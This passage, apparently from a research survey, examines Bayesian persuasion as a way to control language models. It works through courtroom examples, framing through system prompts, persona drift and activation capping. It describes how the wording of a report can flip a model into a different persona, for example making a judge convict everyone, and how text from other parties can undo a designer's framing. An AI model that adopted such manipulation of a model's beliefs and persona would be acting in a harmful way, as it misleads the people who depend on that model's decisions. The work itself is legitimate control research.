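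A designer could infer the set of possible priors from the model's past decisions. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) assumes that the sender has seen how often people with the receiver's preferences chose each action, but not what information they had. The sender treats every prior that could explain those choices as possible. Suppose earlier judges convicted 20 percent of defendants and each needed a posterior probability of guilt of at least 0.5 to do so. By Bayes plausibility, their prior was at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. It was at most 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, because the posterior was at most 1 for defendants they convicted and 0.5 for those they acquitted. This range is wide, but logs of a model's decisions are easy to collect, and the designer doesn't have to ask the model for its beliefs. The logs must come from the same persona that will make the future decisions.

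A designer may also not know what other information the receiver has or will get. The economists Ju Hu and Xi Weng (2021) and Piotr Dworczak and Alessandro Pavan (2022) studied this problem. According to *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs*, Hu and Weng's designer first finds the policies with the best worst case, then picks from these the one that does best under its own conjecture about the receiver.

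A small amount of outside information can ruin the prosecutor's usual policy. Of every 100 defendants, 60 get a "g", and 30 of those are guilty. Suppose a witness comes forward in one of the 30 guilty cases and in none of the innocent ones, and the judge knows this. She convicts that defendant. In the other 59 cases, the witness's absence is weak evidence of innocence, so the probability she assigns to guilt falls from 0.5 to 29/59, or about 0.49. She acquits all 59, and the number of convictions drops from 60 to 1.

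Full disclosure always gives the prosecutor 30 convictions, because no witness can change the mind of a judge who is already certain. If the outside source could be anything, every policy that leaves the judge in doubt guarantees fewer. This matters for models that can search the web or consult other models before they decide. The designer can improve on that guarantee only by limiting what else the model can learn or by finding out how its other sources behave.

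### Learning from repeated play

A designer who knows nothing about a fixed prior can still find the right policy by trial and error, and *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024) speeds this up with binary search. The prosecutor begins by returning "g" for half of innocent defendants. Each time the judge sees a "g", the prosecutor raises the share if she convicts and lowers it if she acquits, halving the range of possible values. After ten such decisions, he knows the right share to within 0.001.

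*Learning to Design Information* (2026) contrasts this kind of learning with methods that estimate the prior from how often each state occurs, which are subject to sampling error. For example, *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (2021) gives an algorithm whose total loss over T rounds grows roughly as √T. It also proves that, in its setting, no algorithm that keeps its recommendations persuasive can do much better in the worst case. Over 10,000 rounds, the loss is on the order of 100 rounds' worth of payoff, or about 1 percent per round.

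Binary search is fast because it treats every answer as final, so it can fail when personas vary. Suppose the usual judge has a prior of 0.2 and the search has narrowed the share to between 1/4 and 1/2. The prosecutor tries 3/8, but this time a judge with a prior of 0.3 answers, and she convicts. The search then tries only values above 3/8, and the usual judge will acquit at all of them. A designer could repeat each test several times, but learning would be slower.

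Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, don't assume that either the designer or the agent has a prior. In their example, a drug company designs a clinical trial for each new drug, and a regulator decides whether to approve it. Afterwards, both learn whether the drug was good. The company uses the record of past drugs to forecast the quality of the next one, then designs the trial as if the forecast were a common prior, leaving some margin in case the regulator's choices are slightly worse than optimal. The method doesn't require good drugs to arrive at a steady rate.

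Camara and colleagues' approach does require a regulator who behaves sensibly, which they define without beliefs, using regret, a measure of how much better an agent could have done in hindsight. They prove that the company can't succeed against every possible regulator. The company can fail even when the regulator does as well as the best fixed rule for responding to each trial design. A regulator with extra information can meet that standard while using the information selectively, in ways that depend on the trial and hurt the company.

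Camara and colleagues compare the regulator to a hare who has an hour to run a mile. The hare can stop, wander and still arrive on time, so the limit hardly restricts it. Their stronger condition, low counterfactual internal regret, requires the regulator to make full use of any information that her own behaviour reveals, including how she would have behaved under trials the company did not run. The company's average loss then shrinks towards zero if she knows no more than the company does. If she may know more, part of the loss remains however long they play.

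A language model with frozen weights may not meet even the weaker condition. Suppose the model judge keeps a prior of 0.2 in every conversation although 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor returns "g" for every guilty defendant and 40 percent of the innocent. A "g" raises the judge's probability of guilt only to 0.385, so it acquits. But 30 of the 58 defendants per 100 who get a "g" are guilty, so convicting all 58 would give 2 more correct verdicts than acquitting them. This loss never shrinks because the judge doesn't learn from the record.

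The designer could put the record of past cases into the model's context and hope that the model adapts. For this to work, someone must reveal the truth after every case, which is easier for a drug or a forecast than for a criminal charge. Learning is also slow. The part of Camara and colleagues' bound that comes from forecasting error falls with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. In one long conversation, the designer's early mistakes also stay in the context and may affect the model's later responses.

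### Choosing the prior by framing

In Dütting and colleagues' model, the designer influences the receiver's prior instead of taking it as given, as we have assumed so far. The designer first chooses a framing, which is a message that does not depend on the state, such as a brand's slogan. The framing gives the receiver a subjective prior, possibly in a way that Bayes' rule would not justify. The designer then sends a signal that does depend on the state, and the receiver updates from the new prior by Bayes' rule. A company might use one slogan for a whole line of clothes and then use discounts on individual items to signal their quality.

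For a given framing, both priors are known, and the designer chooses the policy that maximises its payoff under its own prior, provided the receiver wants to follow each recommendation under hers. Dütting and colleagues also let the designer choose the framing. In the courtroom example, a framing that moved the judge's prior probability of guilt from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the highest achievable conviction rate from 47.5 to 60 percent, and moving it to 0.4 would raise the rate to 77 percent. At 0.5, she would convict everyone without an investigation.

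Framing removes a protection that the judge has in ordinary Bayesian persuasion. When her prior is correct, seeing the prosecutor's report can't make her worse off on average. If framing moves her prior to 0.4 while 30 percent of defendants are guilty, she gets 53 verdicts out of 100 right, compared with 70 if she had acquitted everyone.

Dütting and colleagues show that when the designer cannot adjust the policy to suit the framing, a tiny change in the prior can have a very large effect. Suppose the investigation returns "g" for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones, and the true rate of guilt is 0.33. A judge whose prior is also 0.33 has a posterior just below 0.5 after a "g", so she never convicts. If framing moves her prior to 1/3, her posterior reaches exactly 0.5 and she convicts about 66 percent of defendants. Finding a nearly optimal framing for a fixed policy can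 also be computationally intractable when there are many states and actions.

When the designer chooses the framing and the information policy together, its best payoff changes smoothly with the receiver's prior, so it can keep the loss in payoff small if it slightly mispredicts the effect of a framing. In the courtroom, a prosecutor who expects a framing to produce a prior of 0.3, but could be wrong by 0.02, can design for 0.28. If the prior is 0.3 as expected, he wins convictions in 57 percent of cases instead of 60. Without this margin, the judge may acquit everyone if the prior is slightly below 0.3.

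Dütting and colleagues tried joint design on an invented outdoor brand that wants to attract fashion-conscious buyers. One language model proposed slogans and product descriptions, a second estimated what buyers would then believe about the clothes, and a third scored the text for accuracy. A standard solver found the best discount policy for the estimated belief, and the first model used the results to revise its text. To check the estimates, the researchers compared beliefs from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 with those of 55 people who read the same advertisement. GPT-5.2's beliefs were very close to the people's average, and Claude ranked the four kinds of product in the same order as the people did.

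This comparison used one advertisement, and the payoffs were calculated, since no buyer received the resulting offers. The search also achieved a lower payoff than a free choice of prior would have allowed, because no wording it found could make buyers believe exactly what suited the brand.

If the receiver is itself a language model, the system prompt is an obvious place for framing, and a persona is a particularly strong form of framing. A developer who can choose between a judge with a prior of 0.2 and one with a prior of 0.3 doesn't have to find out which one will answer. But the developer must know what prior each prompt produces, and that prior must last until the decision. A designer who doesn't control the system prompt can frame the decision only through the wording of its own messages, and another party's instructions may undo the effect.

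Dütting and colleagues also separate framing from signal by keeping the framing the same in every state and varying only the signal. A language model receives both as text, so the designer can separate them only by wording every report identically except for the result.

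## Whether persona shifts defeat control by persuasion

Even when two reports differ only in their result, the result is itself text and may change which persona answers. How much this matters depends on what the case for persuasion-based control assumes:

1. The model has a prior over the states that matter, and the designer knows it.
2. The designer controls information that the model lacks, and can commit to an announced policy.
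3. The model believes the announcement and updates from its prior by Bayes' rule, whichever signal arrives.
4. The model acts on its posterior, and the designer knows its aims.

If all four premises hold, the designer can make the action it wants more likely without changing the model's payoffs or weights. A change of persona could undermine every premise except the second.

### A small model advising larger ones

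In *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed steering large language models this way instead of retraining them. A small model, the Advisor, acts as the designer, and a larger one is the Receiver. For each mathematics or programming problem, Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote seven pieces of information, such as the known data, the method and the likely errors. The Advisor observes the state, which is one of these pieces, and sends a signal. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the seven pieces, and the Receiver answers the problem using a piece drawn from that posterior.

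For the shared prior, Bai and colleagues took the probability that a model would write each of the seven pieces after reading the problem, and scaled these probabilities to add up to 1. This prior measures how likely the model is to write each piece, rather than how likely each answer is to be correct. They did not ask the Receiver for its own prior.

The Advisors were GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion. The average scores of eleven Receivers on each task, in percent, were:

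| Information given to the Receiver | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 7.1 | 30.6 |
| All seven pieces | 40.8 | 11.6 | 29.2 |
| One piece drawn from the prior | 43.5 | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| One piece, GPT-2 advising | 47.6 | 11.2 | 32.5 |
| One piece, Phi-2 advising | 53.2 | 12.7 | 35.6 |

Bai and colleagues report that advice from Phi-2 brings improvements of 22.5, 39 and 24.7 percent over a piece drawn from the prior. Compared with no information, however, the gains are 17.9, 5.6 and 5 percentage points. In school mathematics, the best Receiver, Llama3-8B-Instruct, gained the least, going from 73.5 to 75.4 percent.

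These results show that a small model can pick useful hints for a larger one, but they hardly test persuasion. The researchers' code applied Bayes' rule, and the Receiver saw only the outcome. The Receiver prompt printed by Bai and colleagues contains the problem, one piece of information and an instruction to think step by step. It doesn't include an announced policy or a list of the other pieces, so the Receiver had no prior to revise. The Advisor's training also rewarded it for correct answers, so it had no incentive to make its information less precise, the way the prosecutor does. This may be why one Advisor could help eleven Receivers without any information about their beliefs.

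Later work has mostly kept either the advising or the theory. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) trains a small model to write advice for each input to a larger model, and rewards it according to the larger model's output. The paper also reports that an advisor trained with a small model can then advise frontier models. The method needs only a reward, not an estimate of a prior. Li and colleagues, by contrast, keep the Bayesian model and stipulate a common prior.

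### Changes before and between signals

Suppose a designer does not know whether the Assistant or a sceptic will read its report, but whichever persona reads it will read all of it and update from a single prior. The designer then faces a receiver of unknown type. It may need a more cautious policy, but Bayes plausibility still holds for each persona.

The persona may also change between two signals. *ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in long coding sessions across 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one barely drifted in a test of up to 1,500 steps. Compacting the context did not reliably undo the drift. However, the drift was mostly in how the models spoke and described themselves, which need not affect their beliefs about a defendant.

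*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models update their beliefs with Bayesian updating and found that the match got worse over long interactions. In early rounds, beliefs read from the models' internal activity followed Bayes' rule much better than the beliefs the models stated.

A designer can deal with drift between signals by measuring the model's belief again. Suppose a signal is right 80 percent of the time and the Assistant's belief starts at 0.5. A first "high" signal raises the belief to 0.8, and a second would raise it to 0.94. If the persona drifts in between and the belief falls to 0.6, the second signal raises it only to 0.86. The designer can predict this by asking a copy of the model for its belief just before the second signal.

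Planning both signals in advance is harder because the designer has to forecast the drift. Cheng and You say persuasion has to be treated as dynamic when the state changes over time, earlier actions affect later opportunities, or the two parties disagree about when to act. Their list doesn't include a receiver whose belief changes without new information. A designer could add a forecast of the drift to a dynamic model, as long as the drift doesn't depend on which signal came first. If it does, the first signal also affects which receiver gets the second.

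### A signal that changes the receiver

Suppose the Assistant gives a claim a prior of 0.5 and a sceptic gives it 0.2. The signal is again right 80 percent of the time. A "low" signal leaves the Assistant in place, but a "high" one brings on the sceptic, perhaps because it sounds like advertising. The posteriors are

P(true | high) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

P(true | low) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

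By Bayes' rule, the posterior of 0.5 implies a prior of 0.2 and the posterior of 0.2 implies a prior of 0.5, so no single prior produces both. The designer's formula has μ₀ in its denominator, but here the right value of μ₀ depends on which signal the designer uses the formula to choose.

A designer who knew about the sceptic could still predict both posteriors. But the Bayesian method depends on choosing freely among all the spreads of belief that average to the prior, and the designer could no longer do that. The method's limit on persuasion would also disappear. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor can normally get at most 60 convictions out of 100. But if the style of his "g" report gave the judge a harsh persona with a prior of 0.6, he could report "g" for every defendant and she would convict them all. Anyone else whose text reaches the model might be able to change the judge in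 the same way.

Dütting and colleagues leave this case out of their model, calling framing that varies with the state "a strange object". They argue that it would work just like a signal, and that the meaning a designer gives it may conflict with its existing effect on people. A designer could use the colour red to mean that someone is full, although red is known to make people hungry. The "high" signal in the example has the same problem, because the designer means it as evidence for the claim but it also evokes a persona that doubts the claim.

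The designer can allow for some changes of this kind. The economists de Clippel and Zhang, whose theorem Cheng and colleagues state, showed that concavification also works for a receiver who breaks Bayes' rule, as long as her posterior is a fixed function of the correct one. Suppose the sceptic appears whenever the evidence would raise the Assistant's belief to 0.8 or higher, however the report is worded. A correct posterior of 0.8 then always becomes 0.5, and the designer can redraw its payoff graph to match. But if the wording triggers the sceptic, two reports with the same evidence can produce different beliefs, so there is no fixed function to use and the designer would have to test wordings one by one.

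An unknown or drifting persona makes the designer's problem harder, but the theory still applies to each signal. If the signal itself changes the receiver's persona, however, there is no longer the single prior that the theory needs. This problem is worst when the change depends on how the signal is worded.

### A test for a change of receiver

The example suggests an experiment in which researchers would ask copies of a model for its prior, announce a policy, and send each signal to many fresh copies. They would then calculate each copy's implied prior odds by dividing its posterior odds by the strength of the evidence, which is 4 to 1 for a "high" signal that is right 80 percent of the time. If the implied priors differ clearly between "high" and "low" signals, the copies did not all update from the same prior.

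Checking only whether the posteriors average to a prior could miss the change. Posteriors of 0.5 after "high" and 0.2 otherwise pass that check with a prior of 0.317, because "high" would then arrive 39 percent of the time and 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.61 × 0.2 is about 0.317. But Bayes' rule would take a receiver at 0.317 to 0.65 after "high" and 0.10 otherwise. The Martingale Score of He and colleagues uses a different form of the averaging check.

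Distrust could produce the same pair of posteriors. A receiver with one prior of 1/3 who thinks the signal is right only two times out of three would move to 0.5 after "high" and 0.2 after "low". Asking the model for its prior first helps rule this out. If the prior it gives is 0.5, no belief about the policy can explain the results, since one posterior equals the prior and the other is below it.

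The stated prior may be unreliable, so the researchers should also vary the signal's accuracy. The table assumes that the distrustful receiver treats evidence as having the square root of its real strength, so 4 to 1 evidence counts as 2 to 1.

| Announced accuracy | Persona changes: after "high" | Persona changes: after "low" | One distrustful receiver: after "high" | One distrustful receiver: after "low" |
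|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A signal that is right half the time carries no information, so it should not change anyone's probability. If the model still states a lower probability after "high" than after "low", the text itself must have changed something. Researchers would need many repetitions, because a model's answers vary somewhat with wording and reasoning. They should write the same result in several styles to see whether the style or the result makes the difference. They should also have the model make a decision as well as state a probability.

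No published experiment seems to have varied the persona while testing an information policy. Cheng and colleagues came closest, but they varied the receiver's updating rule. One of their receivers applied an exponent of 0.304 to the evidence, so it treated 4-to-1 evidence as only about 1.5 to 1. *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a persuasion benchmark, gives the receiver five personas for each topic, with different experiences, loyalties and reasons for changing their minds, but its persuaders use arguments rather than an announced policy. In a study by He and colleagues, system prompts told models to stick to their prior beliefs or to challenge them, but no designer sent the models signals.

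### Aims and trust

A designer who knew the prior of whichever persona answers could still fail if that persona had a different threshold for acting than he expected. A judge who shares the prosecutor's prior of 0.3 but convicts only if she is at least 70 percent sure of guilt will acquit after his usual "g" signal, because it raises her probability of guilt only to 0.5.

Personas may also differ in how far the same evidence moves them. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) had models simulate people with assigned traits and looked for traits that predicted how much a belief changed. Agreeableness predicted the change for Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, as did ethnicity and level of education for GPT-5.2. Such traits had little effect on the real people in the study. The study used a lenient threshold for selecting predictors, so some of these effects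 may be due to chance, but a designer can't assume that a persona changes only the prior.

Trust in the announced policy may matter even more. Suppose the judge's prior is 0.3, but she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the prosecutor ignores his policy and returns "g" for everyone. She then expects an innocent defendant to get a "g" with probability 0.8 × 3/7 + 0.2, or about 0.54. Her posterior after "g" is 0.44, so she acquits. The prosecutor can get her to convict again by returning "g" for only 2/7 of innocent defendants, which gives him 50 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60.

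If the judge puts the chance of cheating above 3/7, no investigation will persuade her. If she puts it at one half, then even with a perfect investigation, her probability of guilt after hearing "g" is only 0.46. When the prosecutor doesn't know the judge's prior, his safe option is to reveal the truth about every defendant, but this fails if the judge doesn't believe him.

A persona might also ignore the announced policy and respond to its own estimate of the policy from past signals, like the receiver studied in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025). Suppose a judge who does this has seen the results for seven innocent defendants. Under the prosecutor's usual policy, three of them would get a "g" on average, but about 35 percent of the time four or more would. In that case she would overestimate how often innocent defendants get a "g", and would acquit after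 the next "g".

### How firmly post-training holds the Assistant

A defender of persuasion-based control can reply that all this is unlikely in practice, because post-training keeps a chat model in one persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), including researchers from Anthropic, tested how firmly it does so in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play the 275 roles from the experiment that Beckmann and Butlin cite. They then subtracted each model's average internal activity in those roles from its average activity in normal answers, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default persona.

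They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although no one was trying to change the persona. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the persona.

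The result most relevant to persuasion is that the text of a user's message alone predicted much of where the model's next reply would fall along the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction). It predicted little of how far the model had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). The model's position therefore depended mainly on the latest message, which is the designer's signal when a designer sends one.

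Not every signal changes the persona. Technical questions and requests for well-defined tasks kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on itself moved them away. Two dry laboratory reports with opposite results would presumably both keep the Assistant in place. The reply from post-training is therefore fairly strong for routine work and weaker for conversations about feelings or about the model itself. Even for routine work, its strength may depend on the length of the conversation, since *ContextEcho* found drift in coding sessions far longer than 15 turns.

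Developers can also hold the persona in place by force. Lu and colleagues set a floor under the model's position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the direction of the axis and τ is the floor. If the position ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, the formula raises it to τ and otherwise changes nothing. They capped activity in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that assigned a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent. Scores on four tests of ability did not fall overall.

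A model that stays on the Assistant's side of the floor may still change its prior, because the axis measures only distance from the Assistant, and characters at the same distance can be very different. Lu and colleagues give the example of an angel and a demon, where the demon gave more harmful answers. A careful judge and a suspicious one might be equally close to the Assistant and still disagree about guilt. The researchers did not measure beliefs about facts, with or without capping, and none of the three models was a frontier model or used reasoning. A designer who can only send the model text also cannot use capping, because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

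### Policies that tolerate a change of persona

Another reply is that a designer can choose a policy that still works when the prior is slightly wrong. A policy with no margin for error can fail when the prior is off by a tiny amount, as in Dütting and colleagues' courtroom example. They prove that this risk exists for almost any payoffs if the policy has a signal that can occur in every state, as the prosecutor's "g" can.

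*Learning to Design Information* shows how to adapt a policy to a receiver with a somewhat different prior. The new policy mostly keeps the old recommendations but sometimes reveals the state outright, and the designer loses little. The proof covers priors that differ by up to p₀²D/4, where p₀ is the smallest probability the receiver's prior gives to any state and D reflects how strongly the receiver can prefer one action to another. With p₀ = 0.5 and D = 1, this limit is about 0.06. The gap between the Assistant's 0.5 and the sceptic's 0.2 is much larger. A policy may well work for differences above the limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

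Worst-case policies can work despite large shifts, including those the signal causes. Suppose "g" always replaces a judge whose prior for guilt is 0.3 with one whose prior is 0.2. The prosecutor's usual policy then produces no convictions. The cautious policy, which returns "g" for a quarter of innocent defendants, still produces 47.5 per 100 because its "g" persuades either judge. An "i" still proves innocence to both. The policy works because each signal is chosen to suit every judge who might read it, so the judge after "g" can differ from the judge after "i".

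This is the best of the replies, since it doesn't depend on keeping the persona fixed. If a signal changes the receiver, the designer can't find the best policy, but it can still find a good one if it knows the limits of what each persona believes, wants and trusts. The wider the range of personas, the less the designer can guarantee. If the range includes a judge who strongly suspects cheating, no policy can guarantee any convictions.

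### Fixing the persona through the context

Whoever writes the context can try to choose the persona directly. In Dütting and colleagues' model, a designer never gains by picking a framing at random, which suggests that one well-chosen system prompt would be enough. *ContextEcho* also offers some support, since a single "anchor" largely restored the Assistant's manner in the models it tested.

However, models do not always keep to the persona they are instructed to adopt. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) compared the effects of an assigned persona and the story in which a task was set, and found that the story could override the persona. A system prompt might describe a careful judge, while a case file that reads like a thriller leads the model to adopt a different persona. Users, retrieved documents and other AI systems may all add text that the designer didn't write.

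Suppose the designer has full control of the context. A prosecutor who wants only convictions then does not need persuasion if he can get a judge with a prior of 0.5 or more. If the highest prior he can get is 0.4, persuasion still matters a great deal, because that judge convicts nobody without an investigation.

Persuasion is also useful when the right action depends on the state. The designer chooses the persona before it knows whether a particular defendant is guilty, so the choice cannot separate the guilty from the innocent. A designer who wants correct verdicts needs to send the judge information about each case. But that designer would tell her everything it knows, and Bayesian persuasion was developed for designers who gain by withholding information.

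The reply from control of the context is most convincing where the designer has least need to persuade the model. If a system prompt can set the model's aims as well as its beliefs, the designer can ask for a persona that shares the designer's aims, and there is no conflict left to manage by persuasion. But if the model has aims that no prompt can change, the persona may be only a role, and its prior may not determine what the model does when the stakes are high.

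Persuasion remains useful to a designer who can keep the persona steady but can't choose it freely. A company that sends reports to another company's model may be in this position. It can write every report in the same plain style to keep the persona steady, but it has to accept the persona's existing prior, aims and degree of trust.
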